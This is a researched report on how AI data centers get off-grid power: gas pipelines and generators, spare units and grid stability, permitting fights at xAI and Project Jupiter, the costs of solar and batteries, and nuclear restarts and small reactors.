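Building the gas pipeline can take longer than installing the generators. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for new power plants is scheduled to take 19 months from the federal application to first gas. A line that stays inside Texas is regulated mainly by one state agency, so developers there increasingly build their own. But developers of a private line for a single customer can't force landowners to sell, and one refusal can mean a new route.

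The most careful designs guard against a pipeline failure by adding a second pipeline, stored liquefied gas, or machines that can also burn liquid fuel. Fort Spunky, a 432 MW plant that Pacifico Energy plans near Dallas, would have two independent gas supplies, according to Power Magazine.

### Installing the machines

Crews level the site, pour foundations and set each unit in place. They connect gas pipes, cooling and exhaust treatment, then connect the generators to transformers and switchgear. Technicians test the units one at a time before running them together. To install 260 engines on a campus in nine months, crews would have to finish about one a day, but the first few dozen can power the first hall while work continues.

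Water can cause a problem late in the design because some trailer-mounted turbines need a constant supply, which they inject to reduce NOx. Engines with radiators use very little water. Engines also need electricians from the same pool as the data center.

### How many spare units a campus needs

Suppose a campus draws a constant 1,000 MW, including cooling, and needs full power 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that each generator works 95% of the time and that failures are independent. The binomial distribution then gives the chance that enough generators are working.

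| Unit | Units needed to carry the load | Units installed | Total installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW heavy-duty turbine | 2 | 4 | 2,000 MW |
| 100 MW aeroderivative | 10 | 14 | 1,400 MW |
| 50 MW aeroderivative | 20 | 26 | 1,300 MW |
| 4.25 MW engine | 236 | 261 | 1,109 MW |

With small units, the share out of service at any moment stays close to 5%, so the campus needs few spares beyond that. Choosing engines over 100 MW turbines avoids buying about 290 MW of equipment, which would cost nearly $600 million at $2,000 per kilowatt. The savings shrink if many units can fail for the same reason, such as a software fault, a heat wave or a bad batch of parts.

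A buyer can also accept less uptime. Many of Meta's AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. With 100 MW turbines, meeting that target would take 13 units instead of 14.

### Keeping an isolated plant stable

US equipment runs on alternating current that reverses direction in a regular cycle, 60 times a second. If the load suddenly exceeds generation, the difference comes out of the energy in the spinning rotors, and they slow down. On a large grid, thousands of heavy rotors share the strain. An off-grid plant has only its own:

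fall in frequency per second = 60 Hz × shortfall ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotors)

If fourteen 100 MW turbines are running and their rotors store three seconds' worth of full output, they hold 4,200 megawatt-seconds of energy. A sudden 100 MW shortfall would make the frequency fall by about 0.7 Hz per second. On the eastern US grid, it would fall hundreds of times more slowly. Generators disconnect to protect themselves when the frequency drops by a few hertz, so the campus has only seconds to respond before one unit's failure can cause the others to disconnect.

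AI training makes on-site generation harder. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. The generator's shaft becomes harder to turn when the load rises and easier when it falls, which twists the shaft back and forth. If the swings match one of the shaft's natural frequencies, the twisting builds up and can crack the metal. Holbrook and colleagues report swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second at Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries.

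Large drops in load also increase NOx pollution, because the burners in modern turbines keep it low only above roughly half of full output. If the fourteen turbines share the load equally, a fall from 1,000 to 700 MW brings each one down to about half output. Operators can shut some turbines off, but not quickly enough to match the changes in a training run's power use.

Short circuits are a different problem, because breakers detect them by the surge of current they cause. Engines and turbines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, but batteries, solar panels and fuel cells connect through electronics that limit them to about 1.2 to 2 times. That may be too little for ordinary breakers to distinguish a short circuit from a heavy load.

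Most off-grid designs therefore combine several devices:

| Device | What it contributes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Responds within a fraction of a second, smooths swings and carries load for minutes or hours while spare units start | Little short-circuit current |
| Flywheel | Absorbs frequent swings with little wear by speeding up and slowing down | Stores only seconds to minutes of energy |
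| Synchronous condenser, a generator that spins without an engine | Inertia, short-circuit current and steady voltage | Can't supply power for more than a few seconds |

Batteries need to supply only a modest amount of energy to cover for one failed generator. If a 100 MW turbine stops and a spare takes eight minutes to reach full power, they have to supply about 13 megawatt-hours. But they must deliver the full 100 MW immediately, and smoothing the swings in power demand from a training run may take much more power than that. Liberty Energy, which builds on-site plants, reported in July 2026 that battery power averages half of gas capacity across its data-center customers.

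Fuel cells respond too slowly to sudden changes in power demand, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but release it faster. Holbrook and colleagues estimate about two megawatts of supercapacitors for every three megawatts of fuel cells. They also report hearing more talk of reliability problems at on-site plants in general, but public failure records are too sparse to show how common these problems are.

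### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

xAI began powering Colossus 1 in 2024 with trailer-mounted gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection. By the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers had counted 35 turbines there from aerial photographs, and none had an air permit. Local officials treated them as temporary. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood nearby with a long history of industrial pollution, complained of fumes and feared for their breathing. City-commissioned tests found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but critics objected that the tests left out ozone, which forms when NOx reacts in sunlight.

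The civil-rights group NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue. The county approved permits for 15 turbines two weeks later. Grid power has since become the site's main supply.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi allowed trailer-mounted turbines to run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, its Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Southaven residents have complained about pollution and constant noise.

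As of September 2026, opponents were challenging Mississippi's exemption in federal court. They have a serious argument, because the federal exemption for portable machines covers piston engines but not turbines of this size, as the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in a January 2026 rule. The later permit may protect the plant's future operation without settling whether its earlier operation was legal.

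Fines may not deter a company in a hurry. The maximum federal penalty is about $124,000 a day per violation, or $45 million a year, far less than the revenue from a large data center. A court could count each turbine as a separate violation, which would make the total much larger. But the greater risk for an AI company is an order to shut the turbines down.

### OpenAI's engines in Shackelford County

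OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County has 1.4 GW of planned IT power and more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that it was about to start operating. Its full planned IT capacity would equal nearly half of the behind-the-meter IT capacity they expected to be running in the United States at the end of the year.

The engines total at least 2.1 GW. If cooling and losses add 20 to 40% to the IT power, as Epoch AI usually assumes, the campus will draw 1.7 to 2 GW at full load. That leaves 8 to 26% spare, compared with 11% in the example above. The plant could plausibly reach 99.9% availability if the engines are as reliable as assumed.

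Keeping the engines reliable will take a permanent workforce. On Caterpillar's illustrative schedule, an engine running 8,000 hours a year needs cylinder-head work about every two and a half years. A fleet of 500 engines would need about 200 of these jobs a year, plus 50 to 67 major overhauls a year once the fleet is older. Crews can service one engine at a time without the campus losing power. Nobody has run a data center on this many engines for long enough to know how often the rest of the plant will fail.

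### Oracle's Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a campus with 1.3 GW of IT power that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in southern New Mexico. In November 2025, its developers applied to power it with two separate turbine plants, each with emissions just below the 250-ton limit. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the application asked for a legal cap of 248.9 tons. The state Environment Department said it couldn't realistically enforce a cap so close to the limit, and the developers lowered both caps to 245 tons.

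The public then submitted more than 7,000 comments, and the department agreed to hold a hearing. *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits* (Prokop, 2026) reported in March that the hearing would delay the decision by several months. On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells. Oracle (2026) says the campus will have only a small grid connection, mainly for offices and for starting and testing equipment, and won't rely on diesel generators.

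The new design would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92% less than the two turbine plants could emit under their caps. Its potential greenhouse-gas emissions are still very large, at 8.8 million tons a year (Willis, 2026, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*). That is about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour at full output, typical for efficient gas generation. State staff noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in newer modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

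Meanwhile, the pipeline fell behind schedule. Transwestern, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer, had applied in January for fast federal approval of a line about 18 miles long, but FERC's staff objected to the expedited process. Construction Owners' *BLM Expedites Green Chile Pipeline Review* (2026) reports that the federal land agency approved construction on its land in May. News From The States reported that New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused permission to cross state land. The contract called for gas by August 15, 2026, but the pipeline had no approved route on that date.

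An environmental group then cited the missing pipeline to argue before the state Supreme Court that the air permit hearing was premature, according to KANW (2026), and the court paused the process in August. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reported that the court unanimously lifted the pause and rejected the challenge on September 17. The ruling let the hearing process resume but did not grant the permit.

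The department had until November 23 to decide. Early that month, the state and the developers asked to delay the hearing. This was the developers' first request for more time, and the finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

Transwestern now aims to deliver gas on February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues thought April or May was more likely and expected the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. Three months earlier, others at the same firm had not expected first power until 2029. The 2027 date still depends on federal approval of the pipeline. In October, New Mexico's attorney general was contesting the federal review, which he called "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

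Even with gas and a permit, the campus would face an engineering risk. By Holbrook and colleagues' ratio, it would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, 28 times as much as the largest existing installation they cite. Oracle can reduce that risk by starting with one hall and testing the system under a real training load before connecting the rest.

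## Running a data center on solar panels and batteries

A campus powered only by solar panels and batteries needs no gas pipeline, no place in the queue for turbines, and no air permit for generators. Factories already make panels and batteries in enormous numbers. Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, argues that they are the fastest way to power AI at a very large scale. But a data center runs all night and all winter, so the solar plant's capacity has to be many times the load it serves.

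### Sizing a plant for a constant gigawatt

A campus in West Texas that draws a constant 1 GW, including cooling, uses 24 GWh a day. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) gives sun-tracking panels there a capacity factor of 28.4%, meaning their output averages 28.4% of their nameplate capacity. One gigawatt of panels therefore produces about 6.8 GWh on an average day.

On such a day, the panels might carry the load for ten hours and batteries for the other 14. If the batteries return 90% of the energy that goes into them, the campus needs:

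panels ≈ (10 GWh + 14 GWh ÷ 0.9) ÷ 6.8 GWh per GW ≈ 3.8 GW

The batteries have to hold 14 GWh, or about 16 GWh for longer winter nights. S&P Global expects US panels to cost about $1.1 million per megawatt in 2028 and batteries about $210 per kilowatt-hour, so this plant would cost about $7.6 billion. S&P Global's own design, scaled up from 627 MW, is similar, with 4.3 GW of panels and 14 GWh of batteries. It would not supply enough power during several cloudy days in a row, or when snow stayed on the panels.

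Bad weather more than doubles the cost. Suppose the worst winter week has four days with 40% of average sunshine and a fifth day with only 15%. To get through the 40% days, the campus needs two and a half times as many panels, or 9.5 GW. (Adding batteries instead would cost about twice as much.) On the darkest day, those panels still fall 16 GWh short, so the batteries have to double to 32 GWh. This brings the plant's cost to about $17 billion. At roughly 4.2 acres per megawatt, the panels cover about 40,000 acres, or 62 square miles, nearly three times the area of Manhattan.

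For most of the year, a solar plant built to run a data center with batteries wastes most of the energy it could produce. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) models solar plants for AI data centers at 4,317 US locations. In its design for Albuquerque, solar output on a summer day peaks at about eight times the load, and most of the midday energy can't be used or stored.

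Newkirk and colleagues also found that cost depends much more on the worst five days than on yearly sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sun over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. A buyer should therefore ask for many years of daily weather data. They sized their plants for a typical year, and when they tested 14 actual years at 28 sites, the average cost was about 4.5% higher.

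### The 2024 off-grid study

A small amount of gas can replace the panels and batteries that a site needs only in its least sunny weeks. *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a December 2024 study by five authors from the payments company Stripe, the developer Scale Microgrids and the software firm Paces, examines systems that combine solar, batteries and gas. Its model uses hourly weather data for a location to simulate how power would flow among the panels, batteries, generators and data center, then calculates the cost of energy. The team ran the model for thousands of equipment combinations and kept the cheapest at each share of energy from solar.

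A system that got 44% of its energy from solar cost $93 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for off-grid gas turbines alone, Heatmap reported. At 90% solar, the cost was $109. Every version had enough gas generators to carry 125% of the load and was expected to be at least 99% reliable. Beyond 90% solar, costs rose steeply because covering the last few cloudy days required much more equipment.

Paces also searched the US Southwest for suitable land near gas pipelines. It found room for 1,200 GW of data centers and the solar plants to power them, mostly in West Texas, and 95% of the parcels were privately owned, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). Private ownership avoids federal land reviews, but a developer may have to buy or lease from dozens of owners.

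### The same comparison at 2026 prices

The table recalculates the comparison for a constant 1 GW load. The US column uses S&P Global's prices. The world column uses $708 per kilowatt for panels, the 2024 average in Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*, and $140 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the 2025 figure from Dardour and Zamora (2026). The first three rows include 1.25 GW of gas engines at $2,000 per kilowatt, burning gas priced at $4 per million British thermal units. All rows assume a 7% annual cost of capital over 20 years. The sizes for 44% and 90% are rough estimates, and the costs exclude maintenance, battery replacement and tax credits.

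| Solar share | Panels | Batteries | Capital, US prices | Cost per MWh, US prices | Cost per MWh, world prices | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion | $57 | $57 | $86 |
| 44% | 1.7 GW | 3 GWh | $5.0 billion | $71 | $61 | $93 |
| 90% | 5 GW | 16 GWh | $11.5 billion | $126 | $92 | $109 |
| Nearly all, no gas | 9.5 GW | 32 GWh | $17.3 billion | $187 | $121 | — |

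The study's dollar figures aren't directly comparable with the others because it uses different assumptions about financing and equipment, so the premiums over gas are more informative. In the study, a 90% solar system cost 27% more than gas alone. In the table, it costs more than twice as much as gas at US prices and about 60% more at world prices. The 44% system cost 8% more than gas in the study. In the table, it costs about a quarter more at US prices and 7% more at world prices.

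Ember's *Batteries now cheap enough to deliver solar when it is needed* puts the price of a complete battery project outside China and the United States at about $125 per kilowatt-hour, including installation, after equipment prices fell 40% in 2024. Cheaper batteries should have helped solar, but American buyers pay more than this, partly because of tariffs on Asian panels and Chinese batteries.

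Tax rules matter even more, since a 30% federal credit on both panels and batteries would cut the cost of the 90% system from $126 to about $98. Under the tax law of July 2025, a solar plant that starts construction after July 4, 2026 gets the credit only if it is running by the end of 2027, which is probably too soon for a gigawatt campus that starts now. Batteries remain eligible for longer, but only if they don't rely too heavily on Chinese parts. With the battery credit alone, the 90% system would cost about $116.

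Gas equipment has also become more expensive since 2024, but this gives solar little advantage, because even a 90% solar campus needs enough generators to carry the whole load on a dark day. Solar saves money only on fuel. Gas would have to cost about $8 per million British thermal units for the 44% system to pay for itself through fuel savings, and about $14 for the 90% system.

Gas backup saves about $6 billion compared with the version without gas. An air permit is also much easier to get for the backup generators than for an all-gas campus. If they supply 10% of the energy, at the emission rate used in the previous section, they emit about 97 tons of NOx a year, well below the 250-ton limit. The owner can then accept a legal cap on their running hours without hurting the data center. Where there is no pipeline, the backup could burn diesel, though a gigawatt would use around 200 tanker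 loads on a day without sun.

Published cost estimates for nearly constant solar power vary widely. Researchers at Ember found that Las Vegas could get 60% of its power from solar and batteries at $65 per megawatt-hour and 98% at $104, according to Volts. Energy-Storage.news reports that some Chinese projects could deliver 99% reliability for about $46. Newkirk and colleagues calculate $270 to $330 for 99% reliability in West Texas. Part of the difference is that they measure reliability by the share of hours in which the plant meets the full load, while the Las Vegas percentages are shares of total energy, which is an easier standard. They also use older cost data for equipment and include a full battery replacement after 13 years. The buyer for a US project should expect to pay between the table's $187 and the top West Texas estimate of $330.

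### When speed pays for the difference

Delaying a gigawatt of computing by a year could cost an AI company $15 billion, by the conservative estimate in the first section. The 90% solar plant costs about $9 billion more than gas engines alone, so it pays for itself if it brings the campus online seven months sooner. The plant without gas would have to bring the campus online about a year sooner to pay for itself.

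Newkirk and colleagues ran a more detailed version of this calculation. They assumed that a solar plant takes 24 months to build and a gas-turbine plant about four years, and valued each idle chip at its rental price of $2.40 an hour. Including the cost of waiting for power, solar with direct-current wiring was the cheapest option in 85% of locations. If gas plants took three years, the share fell to about 55%.

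The study's gas option included only turbines, but reciprocating engines are often available sooner. A buyer who can get engines and a pipeline within two years gains little or no time by choosing solar. The result supports solar where turbines are the only alternative, or where the pipeline or air permit would take years.

Another advantage of solar is that the 90% solar campus could open before any of its generators arrived, as long as it shut down some chips in bad weather. It would lose about a tenth of its computing until the generators came. In the long run, that loss is worth avoiding. An AI chip and its share of cooling use about a kilowatt-hour every hour, so at $2.40 an hour per chip, running 99% of the time instead of 90% is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is enough to justify the increase in nearly every climate the researchers tested, but going to 99.9% was not worthwhile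 at any location.

### Handmer's case and the objections to it

Handmer starts from the fact that solar panels and batteries are standardized factory products. He estimated in 2024 that each doubling of production cut the cost of panels by about 44% and the cost of batteries by about 23%. He also pointed out that power is a small part of the cost of an AI campus, pricing a 1 GW data center at about $60 billion, including less than $4 billion for the solar plant and batteries. He expected the panels and batteries to take about as long to obtain and permit as the servers and buildings, so the power supply wouldn't delay the chips.

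Duncan Campbell of Scale Microgrids told Heatmap that most other ways to power a campus depend on finding a rare site, such as an old steel mill with a good grid connection. Solar needs only sunny land, he said, so a company could use the same plan for 10 GW as for 1 GW.

The $4 billion figure looks much too low for the United States today. The plant that covers only ordinary nights costs nearly twice that, and the winter-proof version, at $17 billion, costs over four times that. But $17 billion is still less than a third of the price of the whole campus, so Handmer's main economic point holds for a buyer with enough capital. A developer who has to borrow would find it much harder to justify spending seven times the price of a gas plant before earning any revenue.

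Land is a more serious obstacle to speed. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW campus with 19.7 square miles of panels and 0.04 square miles of gas generators. Newkirk and colleagues found that the price of land hardly affects the cost of power, but they assumed that developers could get land without delay. A neighbor who refuses to sell or a survey that finds a protected species can force a new layout.

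The remaining objection is that inverters may supply too little current in a short circuit to trip ordinary breakers. A designer can add synchronous condensers or use grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a simulation in which grid-forming batteries and solar panels kept a 300 MW off-grid campus within tight limits with no spinning machines. The result is encouraging, but nobody has tested such a system on a real campus of that size.

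Newkirk and colleagues estimate that direct-current wiring avoids most of the inverters and cuts costs by 18% on average. But direct current is harder for a breaker to stop, because it never drops to zero as alternating current does twice in every cycle. Available direct-current breakers can protect only about 2 MW each at data-hall voltage, so a gigawatt campus would need around 500 separate blocks. Some of the equipment isn't on the market yet, and engineers haven't agreed on standards. A buyer in a hurry would be safer paying more for alternating current.

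### What is running and what is planned

The best-known working example is a small site that the data-center company Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials opened in June 2025 at Redwood's campus in Sparks, Nevada. It has a solar array and second-hand electric-car batteries, with a combined rating of 12 MW and 63 MWh, and originally powered four data-center modules. Redwood says the site took just under four months to build.

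Crusoe (2026) reports that the system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of downtime. If those months began at the launch, they included December, the hardest month for solar. Latitude Media described the site as off-grid when it opened, but it reportedly has a grid connection as backup. Unless the companies disclose how much energy came from the grid, we can't infer much from the figure about how well the solar panels and batteries would have done alone. The figure is better evidence that used car batteries can run a data center reliably. In March 2026, the companies announced an expansion to 24 modules.

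Larger projects are mostly still proposals. The developer Zenith Volts proposes a campus of at least 1.25 GW in Chaves County, New Mexico, with solar, gas and batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Pacifico, Zenith Volts and Fermi America propose gigawatt-scale energy solutions with BESS*. The developer promises to open it by November 2027. But even if solar panels covered the whole 8,500-acre site, they would total only about 2 GW and supply less than half of the campus's energy. No campus of hundreds of megawatts that would run mainly on its own solar and batteries appears to be under construction in the United States.

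A project in Abu Dhabi will be a better test of the idea at full scale. The state-owned energy company Masdar is building 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW to the grid. It began construction in October 2025, aims to finish in 2027 and expects to spend about $6 billion. At the world prices in the table, that equipment would cost nearly the same. Abu Dhabi has much milder winters than most of the United States, so an American plant with the same equipment would fall short of 1 GW more often.

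Crusoe is also preparing for longer gaps in supply. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* reports that it has ordered 12 GWh of iron-air batteries from Form Energy. Form designs these to discharge for about 100 hours, compared with four to ten for most lithium batteries. Discharged over 100 hours, 12 GWh would supply 120 MW, enough to cover a four-day storm at that load. Batteries like these could replace much of the gas backup if they prove cheap and reliable.

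### How fast crews can build

US solar projects take an average of 1.44 years to develop and battery projects 1.69 years, compared with 2.58 years for simple-cycle gas turbines and four years for combined-cycle plants, according to SEIA's *Speed to Deploy*. SEIA is the solar industry's trade group, and most of the plants it averaged are far smaller than a gigawatt campus needs.

One of the largest US examples, the Gemini project near Las Vegas, has 690 MW of solar and about 1.4 GWh of batteries. Crews started in 2022 and finished in July 2024. A gigawatt campus that could run through winter would need about 14 times as many panels and 23 times as much storage. It wouldn't take 14 times as long to build, because crews can work on many blocks at once. By Reinhardt's figures, a gigawatt campus with some gas backup needs about 10 million panels, so crews would have to install more than 27,000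 a day to finish in a year.

*Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a North American Clean Energy article by the same team as the 2024 study, says a well-planned project could open in 12 to 18 months. That is plausible for the first few hundred megawatts on land the developer already controls. For a full gigawatt, 24 months is a safer assumption, plus any time spent assembling land. The plant can start in stages, since each finished block of panels and batteries can power its own hall.

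### What limits a tenfold rise

The United States added 43 GW of solar in 2025, according to Calpine Energy Solutions' *Solar's Pole Position* (2026). Data centers that get 90% of their electricity from solar need 5 GW of panels for each gigawatt of computing, so those additions could have supplied 8.6 GW of data centers. SemiAnalysis expects 84 GW of new US data centers in 2030. Powering them the same way would take 420 GW of panels in one year, almost ten times the 2025 total, and about 1,340 GWh of batteries.

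Panels are probably the easier part. The world installed roughly 650 GW in 2025, and factories, most of them Chinese, could make considerably more. American buyers could get 420 GW a year if the US government lifted its tariffs and other countries accepted losing much of their supply.

Batteries are scarcer than solar panels. Worldwide installations for power grids and buildings totaled about 300 GWh in 2025, less than a quarter of what the 84 GW would need. Car makers use more than 1,000 GWh a year, and AI companies could outbid them for some of it, but production would still have to grow substantially. Ember expects batteries added in 2026 to be able to shift 34% of new solar output to other hours, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). A campus that runs mostly on solar has to shift more than half of its energy.

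Land wouldn't run out soon. The 420 GW of panels would cover about 2,700 square miles, more than the area of Delaware, and the sites in the 2024 study would last about 14 years at that pace. The bottleneck would be buying and surveying the land, then finding crews, inverters and transformers for dozens of enormous sites at once. A twofold or threefold rise within two years seems achievable if spending is unconstrained, because the factories exist and much of the installation work is repetitive. A tenfold rise would probably take until the early 2030s, unless the government removed trade barriers and builders automated much of the installation.

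## Using small or restarted nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor runs through nights and winter storms, needs no gas pipeline, and usually goes 18 to 24 months between refuelings. PJM also gives nuclear a higher accredited capacity than gas. An AI company can get more nuclear power by paying to restart a closed reactor, raise the output of a running one, or build a small new one. Restarting a reactor takes around three years, and raising a running reactor's output takes two to six. Nobody has yet opened a commercial small modular reactor in the United States.

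In most of these deals, the plant sends its electricity into the grid and the AI company pays for it under a long-term contract. The data center may be hundreds of miles away, so it still needs its own grid connection.

### Restarting a closed reactor

When a US reactor closes for good, its owner removes the fuel and gives up the right to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, has no special license for restarts, so the owner asks for an exemption and for amendments that restore the old operating rules. Meanwhile, crews inspect the reactor and repair pumps, pipes and electrical equipment, and new operators train for NRC exams. Workers then load fuel, heat and pressurize the cooling water, start the chain reaction, connect the generator and raise the power in steps.

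| Reactor | Capacity | Closed | Cost or public financing | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Federal loan of up to $1.5 billion and $300 million from the state | Officially by the end of 2026 |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1) | 835 MW | 2019 | About $1.6 billion, including a $1 billion federal loan | Mid-2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Federal loan of up to $1.9 billion | Early 2029 |

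Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, the nuclear company Holtec, originally hoped to restart it in late 2025. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that all the fuel was in place by November 30. Loading took about three months, compared with days for a routine reload, partly because one fuel assembly tilted after the crane released it and Holtec had to build a machine to retrieve it. In October, the Energy Secretary said the plant would restart before the end of the year (Combs, 2026, *Palisades power plant to restart before end of year*). Holtec still had to finish testing and heat the plant before starting the reactor, so full power in early 2027 seems more likely. The plant's main customers are rural electric cooperatives rather than AI companies.

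Crane's owner, Constellation, will sell the reactor's power to Microsoft for 20 years. Constellation gave the $1.6 billion estimate in 2024, and Industrial Info Resources' *Constellation's Deal with Google to Boost Nuclear Capacity* was apparently still using it two years later. The estimate works out to about $1,900 per kilowatt, less than a new gas plant costs. Federal regulators said in July 2026 that the reactor was on track to generate by mid-2027, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (2026). The NRC finished its environmental review in September, but World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) lists an exemption and three license amendments that Constellation had requested.

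Crane also needed rights to send its power into the grid. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights from a plant it owns in Philadelphia.

The Duane Arnold nuclear plant has a 25-year contract with Google, according to World Nuclear News' *US Department of Energy closes loan for Duane Arnold restart* (2026). Federal loans of this kind can cover at most 80% of a project's cost. If the owner, NextEra, uses the whole $1.9 billion loan, the restart must cost at least $2.4 billion, or about $3,900 per kilowatt.

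Hardly any candidates remain after these three. At most other closed US reactors, crews have cut up the equipment inside the reactor or demolished buildings. Supporters sometimes propose restarting Indian Point, near New York City, which once produced about 2 GW, but so much of it has been dismantled that this would be closer to a rebuild. Two half-finished reactors in South Carolina could add 2.2 GW, but they need years of construction.

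### Getting more from running reactors

The NRC sets a maximum heat output for each reactor. More accurate flow meters let operators run reactors up to about 2% closer to that limit. Larger increases in output, up to about 20%, require a new safety analysis, more fresh fuel at each refueling and usually new turbines and pumps. Crews do most of this work while the reactor is shut down for refueling, so missing one shutdown can delay an upgrade by 18 months or more.

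In October 2026, Google agreed to back upgrades at 11 of Constellation's reactors. The upgrades should add 890 MW before the end of 2032, or about 81 MW per reactor, according to *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Peterson Corio, 2026). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion. If all of that pays for the upgrades, they cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, nearly twice as much as a new gas plant. Amazon has signed a similar contract for 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which brings the total for the two deals to almost 1.1 GW, according to *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026).

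The Energy Department wants 5 GW from reactor restarts and output upgrades by 2030. The three restarts provide 2.3 GW, which leaves 2.7 GW for upgrades. Google expects its agreements to supply nearly a quarter of the 5 GW by the end of the decade. The Duane Arnold restart accounts for about half of that, so Google seems to expect only around 0.6 GW from upgrades by then.

### Why small reactors are supposed to be faster

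The last two large reactors built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW. Small modular reactors, usually of 300 MW or less, are meant to avoid such delays and costs. Workers would make large sections in a factory, where they can repeat the same task indoors and catch mistakes early. With a standard design, each project would not have to repeat the engineering and much of the safety review. Smaller units also need less land and cooling water, and the first unit can earn money while crews build the next.

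A small reactor needs many of the same safety systems, guards and specialists as a large one, so each kilowatt costs more at first. Savings from building reactors in factories appear only after many orders. Ontario's power company is building four 300 MW reactors at Darlington for about C$21 billion, or roughly US$12,500 per kilowatt, and expects the first to open around the end of 2030. In 2023, a group of towns in Utah canceled a plant designed by NuScale after the expected price of its power rose by more than half.

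An AI company could accept Darlington's price more easily than its schedule. At that price, a gigawatt costs $12.5 billion, less than the $15 billion the company might forgo if its computing were a year late.

### From a design to a row of reactors

The times below are rough planning ranges for a US project, and some steps can overlap.

| Step | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Design approval | The NRC checks that the reactor stays safe in accidents | 1.5–3.5 years |
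| Site and construction permit | The NRC reviews earthquakes, flooding, emergency plans and effects on the environment | 1.5–2 years |
| Fuel | Suppliers enrich the uranium, make the fuel and test it | 1–3 years if the factories exist |
| First unit | Crews build the plant, the NRC licenses it to operate, and operators test it | 4–6 years |
| Repeat units | Trained crews build the same design again | 2–4 years each, if the factory model works |

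Approvals are getting faster, but construction would still take years. NRC staff took about three and a half years to approve NuScale's first design and less than two for a larger version. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to decide on new applications within 18 months, and AI may shorten the paperwork further. Suppose a company applies in early 2027, gets its permit in mid-2028, and then takes four years to build and test the reactor. The reactor would open in mid-2032, or in early 2031 with no permit wait at all.

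Companies that started earlier have also had delays. TerraPower, a reactor company founded by Bill Gates, planned to open its first reactor, a 345 MW unit in Wyoming, in 2028, but postponed it to 2030 because it had lost its fuel supplier. World Nuclear News reported in a September 2026 headline that the construction company Bechtel was stepping away from a TerraPower project.

### What data-center companies have contracted for

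The largest deals, with the dates that the companies gave when they announced them, are:

| Buyer | Reactor company | Planned capacity | Promised dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos Power | 50 MW in Tennessee, 500 MW in total | 2030 for the first, 2035 for all |
| Meta | Oklo | 1.2 GW in Ohio | First units as early as 2030, all by 2034 |
| Meta | TerraPower | Up to 2.8 GW from eight units | First two as early as 2032, the rest by 2035 |
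| Amazon | X-energy | 320 MW in Washington State, more than 5 GW in total | Early 2030s for the first, 2039 for all |

These come to about 9.5 GW, but hardly any of it is due by 2030. Kairos promises 50 MW, and Oklo might open one or two of its 75 MW reactors. Much of the rest is options and targets that the buyers can drop if the first units go badly.

Announced totals can also include power from existing plants. In January 2026, Meta announced nuclear deals for up to 6.6 GW, but about 2.1 GW of that comes from two Ohio plants that were already running. Such a contract may keep a plant open, but it doesn't add supply.

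### The reactor pilot program

The best evidence that small reactors could arrive sooner comes from a US government program. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to authorize test reactors without an NRC license and to get at least three to criticality (a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction) by July 4, 2026.

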